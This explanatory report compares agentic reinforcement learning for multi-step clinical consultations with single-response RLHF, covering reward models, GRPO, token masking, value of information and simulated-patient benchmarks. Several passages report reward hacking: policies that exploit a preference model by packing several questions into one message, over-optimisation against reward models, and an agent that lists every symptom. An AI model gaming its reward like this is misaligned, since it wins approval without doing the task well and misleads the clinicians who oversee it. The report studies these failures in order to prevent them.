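# Agentic reinforcement learning for multi-step clinical decisions, compared with single-response RLHF

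## Background: rewards, policies and clinical encounters

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Since 2022 developers have used it at scale to turn large language models, which by default only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates one response to a prompt, and a second model fitted to human preferences scores that response. A medical consultation, however, takes several steps. A doctor asks a question, uses the answer to choose the next one, may order a test, and eventually decides that they know enough to act. Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) trains a language model on sequences like this. The model acts over many turns in an environment, usually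 a simulated patient, and its reward depends on the whole encounter.

### How a language model writes, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

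During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to each next token in a large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model contains much knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

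Supervised fine-tuning is the usual remedy. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue next-token training on them, normally computing the loss only on the response tokens so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict questions. The model learns by imitating these examples, which in medicine might be whole consultations showing what a competent doctor tends to say next. But it gets no signal about which of two plausible replies is better, or which replies to avoid.

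### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF supplies that signal. The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and the company then used it, with small changes, to train ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps.

The researchers first had a team of about 40 contractors write example answers, called demonstrations, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

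The researchers next built a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and each ranking was split into pairs (nine responses give 36). The researchers used these pairs to train a language model to output a single score for any prompt and response. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second, so a difference of zero corresponds to a 50% chance and a difference of one to about 73%.

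The last step was policy optimisation. The fine-tuned model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human rated responses at this stage. The researchers reduced each reward by a penalty that grew as the model's token probabilities moved away from those of the supervised model it had started from. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

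The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If training optimises too hard for the reward model's scores, the language model drifts towards responses that score well without being good, a failure known as over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were fairly rough approximations. They predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time for labellers whose rankings weren't used in training, although labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Labellers still preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

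In single-response RLHF, each episode ends once the model has received a prompt, written a response and been given a score. The prompt may contain an earlier conversation, but as Lambert points out, the response does not determine the next prompt. This is important for clinical use because a question to a patient can earn a high score for being polite and sensible, but the episode ends before the patient answers.

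### Preference pairs without a reward model, and answers a program can check

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, addresses the same problem as RLHF without a separate reward model. It trains the model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs, so the model does not learn from new attempts of its own.

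Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still trains on fresh attempts by the model, but it replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against its tests. The name dates from late 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. It suits medical examination questions because each has an answer key. Such checks are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, but they need a correct answer that a program can recognise, and much of a consultation has no such answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a further option, in which a language model acts as the judge. Most of the clinical systems in later sections use a language-model judge in some form.

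All of these choices concern where the reward comes from. The number of decisions in an episode is a separate matter. A model that reasons for several pages before answering a multiple-choice question still gives only one response, and the question already contains every fact it needs.

### One encounter in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google, 2026) trains a language model to conduct text consultations with simulated patients, treating each whole encounter as one episode. A second language model plays each patient and answers from a hidden case file. In one case, a 33-year-old woman writes that her lips are badly swollen, and she suspects an allergy. Two weeks earlier she started lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can cause this swelling (angioedema). The patient model is instructed to mention the drug only if the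 doctor asks for its name or class, so general questions about her health do not reveal it.

The agent first rules out trouble with breathing and swallowing, then asks the patient when the swelling began and whether she has a rash. In its eighth message, it asks about medication, particularly blood-pressure drugs, and she replies that she takes "a blood pressure pill". In its ninth, it asks for the exact name, which she gives. After 16 messages, the agent submits its conclusions through software tools: a recommendation of emergency care, a diagnosis of lisinopril-induced angioedema, a ranked list of alternatives, a plan that begins with stopping the drug, and a clinical note. This example illustrates the terms that recur in the rest of the report.

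| Term | Meaning | In this encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action | The language model under training |
| State | The true situation, including the parts the agent cannot see | Angioedema from a drug she began two weeks ago, and the conversation so far |
| Observation | The information that reaches the agent | "A blood pressure pill" |
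| Action | A message or a tool call | Asking for the drug's name; submitting the diagnosis |
| Turn | One action and the reply it receives | The question about the name, and the answer "lisinopril" |
| Reward | The number that training tries to increase | A score for the diagnosis, the plan, the communication and other parts, less penalties for errors |
| Trajectory | The full record of the encounter | Sixteen messages, the patient's replies and six closing tool calls |
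| Horizon | The maximum number of turns or actions in one trajectory | Sixty messages and eight tool calls |

The gap between state and observation matters most. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to distinguish the two kinds of training. The paper treats single-response training as a one-step decision problem in which the prompt is the entire state and the model sees all of it. It treats agentic RL as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential decisions in which the true state is hidden and the agent must infer it from observations. Some actions in a POMDP, such as asking for the pill's name, are worth taking only for the information they reveal.

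Researchers use the word "action" at different scales, which can cause confusion. Yang and colleagues treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. On that view, nothing outside the model is uncertain, because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. In describing RLHF, Lambert treats a complete response as a single action. Both descriptions are correct for the same training run. For a consultation, the natural unit is the message or tool call, because uncertainty about the patient enters between messages, when she replies.

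### The stages of a consultation

Medical students learn the consultation as a series of stages. The doctor first takes a history, which covers the symptoms, when and how they began, past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family, work and habits. The doctor then examines the patient and orders tests, such as blood tests or scans, if the results could change what happens next. The doctor uses the findings to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain them, and one eventually becomes the leading diagnosis. Management covers treatment, referral, advice and how urgent each is. The doctor also plans follow-up, including when the patient should return and which warning signs should bring them back sooner. The order varies in practice. A doctor may return to the history after a surprising blood result, or start treatment before making a diagnosis in an emergency.

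Simulated encounters usually cover only part of this. Liévin and colleagues' agent cannot examine patients, and it tells them so. It recommends treatment and follow-up in a written plan, but the simulator does not model the treatment's effects on the patient. The encounters are also shorter than real visits. The same team reports an average of about 150 spoken utterances for real visits, against about 21 turns for text consultations with AMIE, an earlier Google research system for clinical conversation.

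Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence to support it. In the case of the swollen lips, a doctor who accepted the patient's theory of an allergy after three or four questions would have had a reasonable explanation for everything known so far, but the patient would have kept taking lisinopril. A single detail can change the likely diagnosis in other cases too. A headache that reached full force within seconds suggests bleeding around the brain, while a slower one suggests migraine, and a recent trip abroad can turn an apparent virus into possible malaria.

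Liévin and colleagues call premature closure the most common source of diagnostic error in clinical practice, citing work from 2002 and 2005, and consider it equally prevalent in AI systems. The second claim has thinner support, since the studies they cite for it observed language models in simulated consultations and did not compare their error rates with those of practising doctors. They are more persuasive in attributing premature closure to a failure of process rather than knowledge, since a model can know that lisinopril causes angioedema and still never ask about it. Examination questions do not expose this weakness because they already include the relevant facts. In practice, each extra question takes time, and each extra test costs money and sometimes carries risk, so a policy also has to choose well when to stop.

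### Clinical reinforcement learning before language models

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to medicine well before language models could hold a consultation. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, built for intensive care patients whose organs were failing because of an infection (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). It learned from the records of 17,083 past admissions, divided into four-hour blocks. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system sorts each block into one of 750 patient states. The actions were 25 dose combinations, five levels of intravenous fluid by five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), and the reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. In a separate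 set of hospital records, Komorowski and colleagues found the lowest mortality among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the system's advice. This is suggestive, but those patients may also have differed from the others in ways the records do not show. A more recent system has only two actions, choosing each hour whether to start vasopressin (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*). It would have started the drug in 87% of patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. Like the AI Clinician, it has been tested only on past records.

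Researchers rely on records because an agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and no hospital could let it make them on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 record-based healthcare studies and found that 45 had tested their systems only against historical data. Three had run a prospective trial with people. The paper also showed that tests against historical data can mislead. It trained insulin-dosing agents on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes. When the data were first grouped into four-hour blocks, every agent did worse than the policy that had generated the data, although evaluation on the same blocked data had predicted large improvements. The experiment did not cover sepsis, but sepsis studies also commonly use four-hour blocks.

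Unlike these systems, language-model agents act by writing sentences and calling tools, so their possible actions cannot be listed in a table of 25 options. Hospital records are also poorly suited to teaching conversation, because a chart does not contain the answer to a question that nobody asked. Most developers therefore train agents in simulation instead, where an agent can ask anything and a missed diagnosis harms no one. Liévin and colleagues generated about 57,000 written cases for this purpose. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was also the agent's starting model, played the patient in each case.

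## How optimising one response differs from optimising a whole encounter

A developer with a simulated patient must still choose whether to train the agent to improve its next message or the outcome of the whole consultation. Only the second objective rewards the agent for the information its questions bring in.

### The two objectives

Single-response RLHF starts from a prompt $x$, drawn from a dataset $D$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, a language model with parameters $\theta$, writes a response $y$, and a reward model gives it the score $r(x,y)$. Developers look for the parameters that maximise

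$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second term is the drift penalty used for InstructGPT, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

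Optimising a single response is the one-step decision problem of Zhang and colleagues, with horizon $T=1$. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), which proposes a training method for longer dialogues, uses an older name for the same structure, the contextual bandit, in which the model makes one choice in a given context and no later choices follow. A developer can force a consultation into this form by treating the conversation so far as the prompt and training only on the last message.

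Agentic RL replaces the single choice with a POMDP. At step $t$ the encounter has a true state $s_t$, which includes the patient's disease and everything else in the hidden case file. The agent has only the history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,\ldots,o_t)$ of its observations and its own earlier actions. It chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment produces a new state and a new observation with probability $P(s_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. After $T$ actions the record is a trajectory $\tau$, and the objective is

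$$J_{\text{agent}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big],\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at one step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. When the only reward comes at the end, the sum reduces to a single number for the encounter. In the system of Liévin and colleagues, which works this way, that number lies between −3 and 3.

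The two kinds of training differ in what the average covers. In $J_{\text{agent}}$ it runs over the patient's replies and the tool results as well as the agent's words, so changing one question alters the information the agent has for its later choices. The drift penalty does not distinguish the two. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, include it in their objective for multi-turn agents, whereas *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration.

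Zhang and colleagues' formalism fits medicine poorly in one respect. It divides an agent's output into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and structured actions such as tool calls, which gather information or alter something. In a consultation, ordinary sentences also gather information, so asking "What is the name of the pill?" is as much an action as ordering a blood test.

### Why the patient's words drop out of the gradient

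The probability of a complete trajectory is a product of terms from the two sides of the conversation. Lambert gives the version in which the agent sees the whole state. With a hidden state it becomes

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_0,o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(s_{t+1},o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The term $\rho$ is the probability of drawing this patient with this opening complaint. Each factor $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the agent chose the action it did, and each $P$ is the probability that the patient or tool responded as it did.

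To improve the policy, the training software needs the gradient of $J_{\text{agent}}$, the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the average reward fastest. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, this gradient equals the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy terms in that sum contain $\theta$. The gradients of $\log\rho$ and $\log P$ are therefore zero, which leaves

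$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{agent}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

This result makes training against a simulated patient practical, because developers can run the simulator and record what happens without needing a formula for how patients behave. However, the derivation requires the patient's behaviour to be independent of $\theta$. If the same language model plays both parts, the patient's copy has to stay fixed while the agent's copy learns.

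The environment still shapes what the agent learns, because it determines which trajectories occur and what they score. If every simulated patient volunteered the name of her medicine, the agent would never get a reward for asking.

The training software has to enforce this cancellation explicitly. A transcript is one string of tokens, and the policy can compute a probability for every token, including the patient's. The probabilities of the patient's tokens depend on $\theta$, even though the policy did not choose those tokens. If the software included them in the gradient, a successful encounter would train the agent to predict the patient's reply, "It is lisinopril", as well as to ask for the drug's name.

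Developers prevent this with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count toward the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to tool results and retrieved passages. The masked text stays in the model's context. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, explains that later turns must still be able to use the retrieved evidence. Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *From Novice to Expert*, apply the same mask during supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories.

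*Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask while training a three-billion-parameter model to use several tools, and the model's reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings for models that used a single tool, and suggests that feedback from several tools may make training less stable. The size of the harm therefore probably varies with the set-up, but the unmasked gradient is wrong in every case.

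### One GRPO update, with tools running

The gradient formula weights every action by the raw reward, which makes learning noisy. For example, a mediocre consultation can earn a high reward if the case is easy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that case, and use the difference, called the advantage. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy.

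Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dispenses with the value model. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same case and uses their average reward as the baseline. If attempt $i$ earns $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. For trajectories with masked tokens, the objective is

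$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k}m_{i,k}\min\!\Big(w_{i,k}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_{i,k},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The index $k$ runs over the tokens of trajectory $i$. The mask $m_{i,k}$ is 1 for the agent's tokens and 0 for all others, and $N_i$ counts the agent's tokens. The ratio $w_{i,k}$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the trajectory. Clipping limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Once a token in a good trajectory is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The same is true of lowering the probability of a token in a bad trajectory once it is below $1-\varepsilon$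 times its old value.

The case of the woman with swollen lips can illustrate one update, using invented rewards. The current policy conducts a group of four separate consultations from the same case file. Random token sampling makes the consultations diverge, and the patient model's replies then increase the differences.

During each consultation, the agent writes until it finishes a message or a tool call. The software passes the message to the patient model or runs the tool, appends the reply to the context, and lets the agent continue. *MedAction* (2026) trains an agent to order diagnostic tests through a simple interface of this kind. On each of at most eight turns, the agent states its current best diagnosis and may include a call to order one test. It stops ordering tests by leaving out the call. A result from the second turn is available when the agent makes its choice on the third.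 The agent's parameters don't change while the consultations run.

The grader then scores the four records. Suppose two agents asked for the name of the pill and received 2.5 and 2.1, while two concluded it was an allergy and received 0.9 and 0.5. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the advantages are roughly +1.21, +0.73, −0.73 and −1.21.

Finally, the software recomputes the probability of each of the agent's tokens and adjusts $\theta$. On the first adjustment, all the ratios equal 1, so clipping has no effect. The adjustment makes tokens in the two better consultations more likely in similar contexts and those in the other two less likely. Every agent token in a consultation receives the same advantage, so a pointless question about dental work in the best consultation gets as much credit as the question that revealed the drug. The section on credit assignment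 discusses this weakness.

### Where the reward comes from, and how long the horizon is

The source of the reward is a separate choice from whether training optimises one response or a whole encounter. People often combine the two by associating human preferences with RLHF and objective task rewards with agentic RL. Zhang and colleagues do this when they call single-step training "preference-based", even though they include models whose reward is a rule that checks the answer. Using GRPO doesn't distinguish agentic RL from single-response training either, since *DeepSeekMath* used it to train single answers to mathematics problems, sampling 64 for each question.

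| Source of the reward | One response | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Labellers rank several answers to one prompt, as for InstructGPT | A judge picks the better of two complete conversations |
| Model grader | A language model scores one answer against a rubric | A language model scores the transcript, diagnosis and plan, as in the work of Liévin and colleagues |
| Checkable answer | A program compares an examination answer with the key | A program compares the final answer with the known one after many tool calls |

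RLHF began with longer horizons. Lambert traces it to 2017 work in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games, and each clip contained many actions. Researchers narrowed it to single responses when they applied it to language models.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms that optimise whole conversations, using judgements about which of two complete conversations is better. In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student, and Google's Gemini Ultra model judged the conversations in place of a human. "Preference" here means a comparison, which a person or a model can supply. *InterMT* (2025) collects human preferences on conversations that mix text and images, and uses them to fit two kinds of reward model. One compares candidate replies at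 the same point in a conversation, and the other compares complete conversations that began with the same question.

Checkable rewards can also cover many steps. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) trains an agent to search stored text through repeated tool calls. The reward combines a model's judgment of whether the answer is correct with the word overlap between that answer and the known one. If the agent runs out of turns without answering, the reward is −1.

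Optimising over a whole conversation does not fix a poor source of reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy on whole conversations with a simulated user, scoring each reply with a preference model and averaging the scores. The policy exploited several of the same weaknesses as in single-turn training, for example by putting several questions in one message. This is a concern for clinical agents because asking many questions at once can look thorough.

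### RLHF as a token-by-token process

One can reasonably object to the label $T=1$, because a single 500-token response already has a long horizon if each token counts as an action, as Yang and colleagues treat it. Lang and colleagues note that their multi-turn formalism also covers this case if each action is one token and the environment adds nothing.

That last condition is what separates it from a consultation. Let $z$ be the patient's disease. The model draws its response $y$ using only the prompt $x$, so once $x$ is known, $y$ carries no further evidence about $z$:

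$$P(z\mid x,y)=P(z\mid x).$$

Longer reasoning can still improve the diagnosis, because the model may work out implications of $x$ that it would otherwise miss. But the model cannot learn which blood-pressure pill the woman takes by reasoning alone. A reply $o$ to a question $a$ comes from outside the model and depends on the case file, so $P(z\mid x,a,o)$ can differ sharply from $P(z\mid x)$. The next section discusses how much such a reply is worth, known as the value of information.

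Oh and colleagues put both views into one model, in which the next state is random only when the agent ends a message and a reply or tool output arrives. Earlier work had shown that, in the deterministic case, the reward behind a trained policy can be recovered from the ratio of its token probabilities to those of the reference model. Random replies add a term equal to the difference between the value of the current state and the expected value of the next one, so the ratio no longer gives the exact reward. Oh and colleagues prove that it still gives the advantage of each action under the optimal policy.

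### Per-turn feedback and the decision to stop

Liévin and colleagues argue more strongly for training on whole encounters. They claim that per-turn supervision, from demonstrations or preferences, cannot teach an agent when to move from history-taking to investigation, or how to reach a diagnosis efficiently.

In their example, the patient has just said that she takes "a blood pressure pill", and a rater must choose between two next messages, one that asks for the drug's name and one that offers a diagnosis of allergy. The question is worth asking only if she knows the name, the name changes the diagnosis, and the agent acts on it. The rater has to choose before finding out any of this. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that a direct answer from a chatbot is usually desirable, but that a rater who can't see how the conversation continues can hardly tell whether asking for details would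 have been better.

Raters who judge only the next message can teach an agent to answer too soon if they prefer complete answers, or to keep asking questions if they prefer thoroughness, because one more sensible question always looks good to them.

The first of these errors may already be common. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed details from real requests to a commercial assistant and gave the incomplete versions to seven language models. No model asked a question first in more than 11% of cases. The researchers blame post-training that rewards direct answers, which is plausible, but they did not train otherwise identical models with and without such rewards. Prompting one model to ask questions raised its rate of asking on the vaguest requests from 2% to 47%. With the same prompt, it also asked questions in response to about 43% of complete requests,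 so the prompt did little to improve its judgement of when to ask.

The argument weakens once the score for a turn includes an estimate of what follows. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\mid h,\,a,\ \text{then follow }\pi\big].$$

The action value $Q^\pi(h, a)$ is the average final reward if the agent, with history $h$, takes action $a$ and then continues under policy $\pi$. Stopping is one of the available actions. Suppose that a correct diagnosis adds 1 to the reward and each question subtracts 0.02. If the agent would be right half the time by stopping now, and 90% of the time after learning the drug's name, then stopping is worth 0.50 and asking is worth 0.88. If a further question would raise its accuracy only from 90% to 91%, stopping is worth 0.90 and asking is worth 0.89. A scorer with access to these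 values could train an agent when to stop by grading one message at a time.

Several methods estimate the value of a response by simulating the turns that follow it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) simulates the user's reply to a clarifying question and the model's next answer, then labels the question by whether that answer is the one the user wanted. If asking first and answering directly do equally well, the method favours answering directly, which discourages needless questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates more of the conversation and scores a response by the conversations that could follow it.

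Zhang, Bao and colleagues provide the most direct test of this difference. Their method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible conversations in advance and compares alternative questions at the same point. It rewards each question for the information it obtains immediately and for the average final result of the paths that follow, with a penalty for every turn. The trained model began with a question on 88% to 91% of incomplete requests and on only 5% of complete ones. When the researchers removed the reward for final results, the model gathered almost as much information per question, but its final answers covered the user's needs less well. On the vaguest requests, the coverage score fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on a scale of 0 to 1.

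Their results also count against Liévin and colleagues' claim about demonstrations. After plain supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring paths, the model asked on 82% to 86% of incomplete requests and 6% of complete ones. Imitation can evidently teach some judgement about when to ask, provided that someone has selected the examples by their final result. These percentages cover only the first decision, whether to ask or answer, so they provide little evidence about when to end a long consultation. The simulated user was also more cooperative than many patients.

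A harder problem for per-turn scoring is that $Q^{\pi}$ depends on the policy $\pi$. Asking for the drug's name has little value if the agent will ignore the answer, but much more once the agent has learned to connect lisinopril with swelling. Scores collected at the start of training can therefore go out of date. Lang and colleagues tested a form of per-turn scoring in which they continued conversations from pairs of alternative replies to the end, labelled the replies by which ending was better, and trained a policy on those labels. A model judge still rated conversations from a policy trained on whole-conversation feedback as better in 59% of comparisons. The labels based on complete continuations also did no better than labels from a judge that was only told to consider a reply's effect on the conversation. Lang and colleagues suggest outdated values as one possible explanation, but they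 did not isolate it. Developers could keep re-estimating the values as the policy changes, but this would require new conversations throughout training, which removes much of the practical difference from agentic RL.

Liévin and colleagues mainly compare their trained agent with its untrained starting model, so they do not test whether a far-sighted per-turn scorer would have done as well. Their work also shows that a reward for the whole encounter does not by itself teach an agent when to stop. Without a length penalty, their agent began listing every possible symptom. They added a penalty that starts at 0.1 for 30 turns and rises to 1.0 at 40, but the median consultation still grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training.

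## Which clinical tasks need a multi-step policy

Agentic RL requires a simulator and many complete encounters, so developers need to know which tasks justify the effort. A task needs a multi-step policy when information is missing at the start, the agent can obtain it but doing so has a downside, and the information could change the agent's action. If nothing is missing, or no answer could change the decision, the agent may as well respond at once. If obtaining information had no downside, a script could collect all of it beforehand and pass it to a model that gives a single response.

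### The value of a test result

Suppose a clinic must choose between routine and emergency care for a patient with a 0.1 probability of an emergency. Each outcome below has an invented value on the same scale.

| Choice | No emergency (probability 0.9) | Emergency (probability 0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 1 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Emergency care | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 |

If the clinic has to act at once, routine care is the better choice, worth 0.80.

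Now suppose the clinic can run a test first. The test detects 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity), correctly clears 90% of patients without one (its specificity), and costs 0.03. Of every 100 such patients, 18 test positive: nine of the ten with an emergency and nine of the 90 without. A positive result therefore raises the probability of an emergency to 0.5, at which point routine care is worth 0 and emergency care 0.60. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.012, and routine care is then worth about 0.976. The average value of testing first is

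$$0.18\times0.60+0.82\times0.976-0.03\approx0.878.$$

The result adds 0.108, which decision theorists call the value of information, and 0.078 remains after paying for the test.

All of this value comes from patients whose care the test changes. With these numbers, emergency care becomes the better choice once the probability of an emergency passes about 0.29. If the patient's initial probability had been 0.01, a positive result would have raised it only to about 0.08, so the clinic would have chosen routine care whatever the result. Testing would then have lowered the expected value by 0.03.

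A second test shows why the order of steps matters. Suppose the clinic can repeat the test for another 0.03, with independent errors. After a positive first result, repeating it raises the expected value from 0.60 to 0.83. After a negative one, even a positive repeat would only bring the probability back to 0.10, so the clinic should stop. Repeating the test only after a positive result is worth 0.919 overall, while testing everyone twice is worth 0.895. The difference comes from choosing each step based on the previous result, which a fixed checklist can't do.

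This kind of calculation is decades old. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) describes early systems that applied it to kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Few hospitals adopted them, partly because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. An agent trained in simulation doesn't need experts to supply these probabilities, but whoever builds the simulator still decides, in effect, how often each answer occurs.

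### The adaptive gap

The same reasoning gives a measure of how much a task rewards gathering information. The adaptive gap is the difference between the value of the best adaptive policy and that of the best fixed action:

$$\text{gap}=V_{\text{oracle}}-\max_a\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[U(\mu,a)\big].$$

$\mu$ is the patient's hidden condition, and $U(\mu,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in that condition. $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the average value, minus the penalty for asking questions, of a policy that always chooses the best next question and stops at the right moment. In the single-test example, the gap is 0.078.

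Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, calculated the gap exactly for two stylised tasks, because they had written the simulators and knew every probability. In acute diagnosis, the agent assesses chest or abdominal symptoms. It can ask about any of 18 yes-or-no findings, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before choosing one of five actions. The gap is 0.161, and the best policy asks 3.9 questions on average. In dose titration, the agent chooses one of three intensities of blood-thinning treatment, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding. The gap is 0.075, and the best policy asks about 2.8 questions on average.

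Although the gap is smaller for dosing, asking questions changes the preferred dose in 85% of the simulated cases. Before deductions for asking, the answers are worth only about 0.16, and the deductions remove about half of that. In acute diagnosis, the answers are worth about 0.28, and the deductions remove 0.12. A small gap also limits what training can achieve, and none of the agents that Murphy and Saenz trained on the dosing task beat the starting model's average score by more than about 0.01.

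These figures describe simulators whose values the researchers set by hand, not from patients' outcomes, so diagnosis may not have the larger gap in a real hospital. The measure also compares the best policy with one that asks nothing, so the gap includes the benefit of a fixed checklist. When the clinic in the earlier example can test twice, the gap is 0.119, but testing everyone twice captures 0.095 of it. A developer deciding whether to train an agent would also want to know how well a good checklist performs.

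### The same case, described in full or discovered by asking

Nobody can calculate the best policy for a realistic case, so researchers compare a model's accuracy when it receives every fact with its accuracy when it has to ask. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a test called CRAFT-MD, which uses 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. In one condition the model reads the complete case, known as a vignette. In another it interviews a simulated patient, who answers in everyday language. Two further conditions, which help to explain any difference, give the model only the patient's opening description or only a one-paragraph summary of what the patient revealed in the interview.

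| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy with four answer choices | Accuracy without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Full interview | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of the interview | 66.9% | 27.2% |

Asking questions raised GPT-4's accuracy over the opening description alone by about 11 points with answer choices and 13 points without them, but it still did far worse than with the vignette. Summarising the interview recovered about four points with answer choices, which suggests that the model had some trouble combining facts scattered across many replies. Without choices, the summary made almost no difference, so most of the shortfall probably came from facts the interview never elicited.

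Better questions might not have recovered all of those facts. Examination vignettes often include physical findings and laboratory results, which a lay patient can hardly report. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* therefore describes a neurosurgical adaptation with a second agent that supplies these findings when the model requests them. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The design is still useful because it changes how the model gets information about a case while keeping the case the same.

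*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) includes tests from the start. In each encounter, one language model plays the doctor, another plays the patient, a third returns examination and test results on request, and a fourth compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. The cases come from examination questions, hospital records and published case challenges, and the doctor normally has 20 interactions before it must give a diagnosis.

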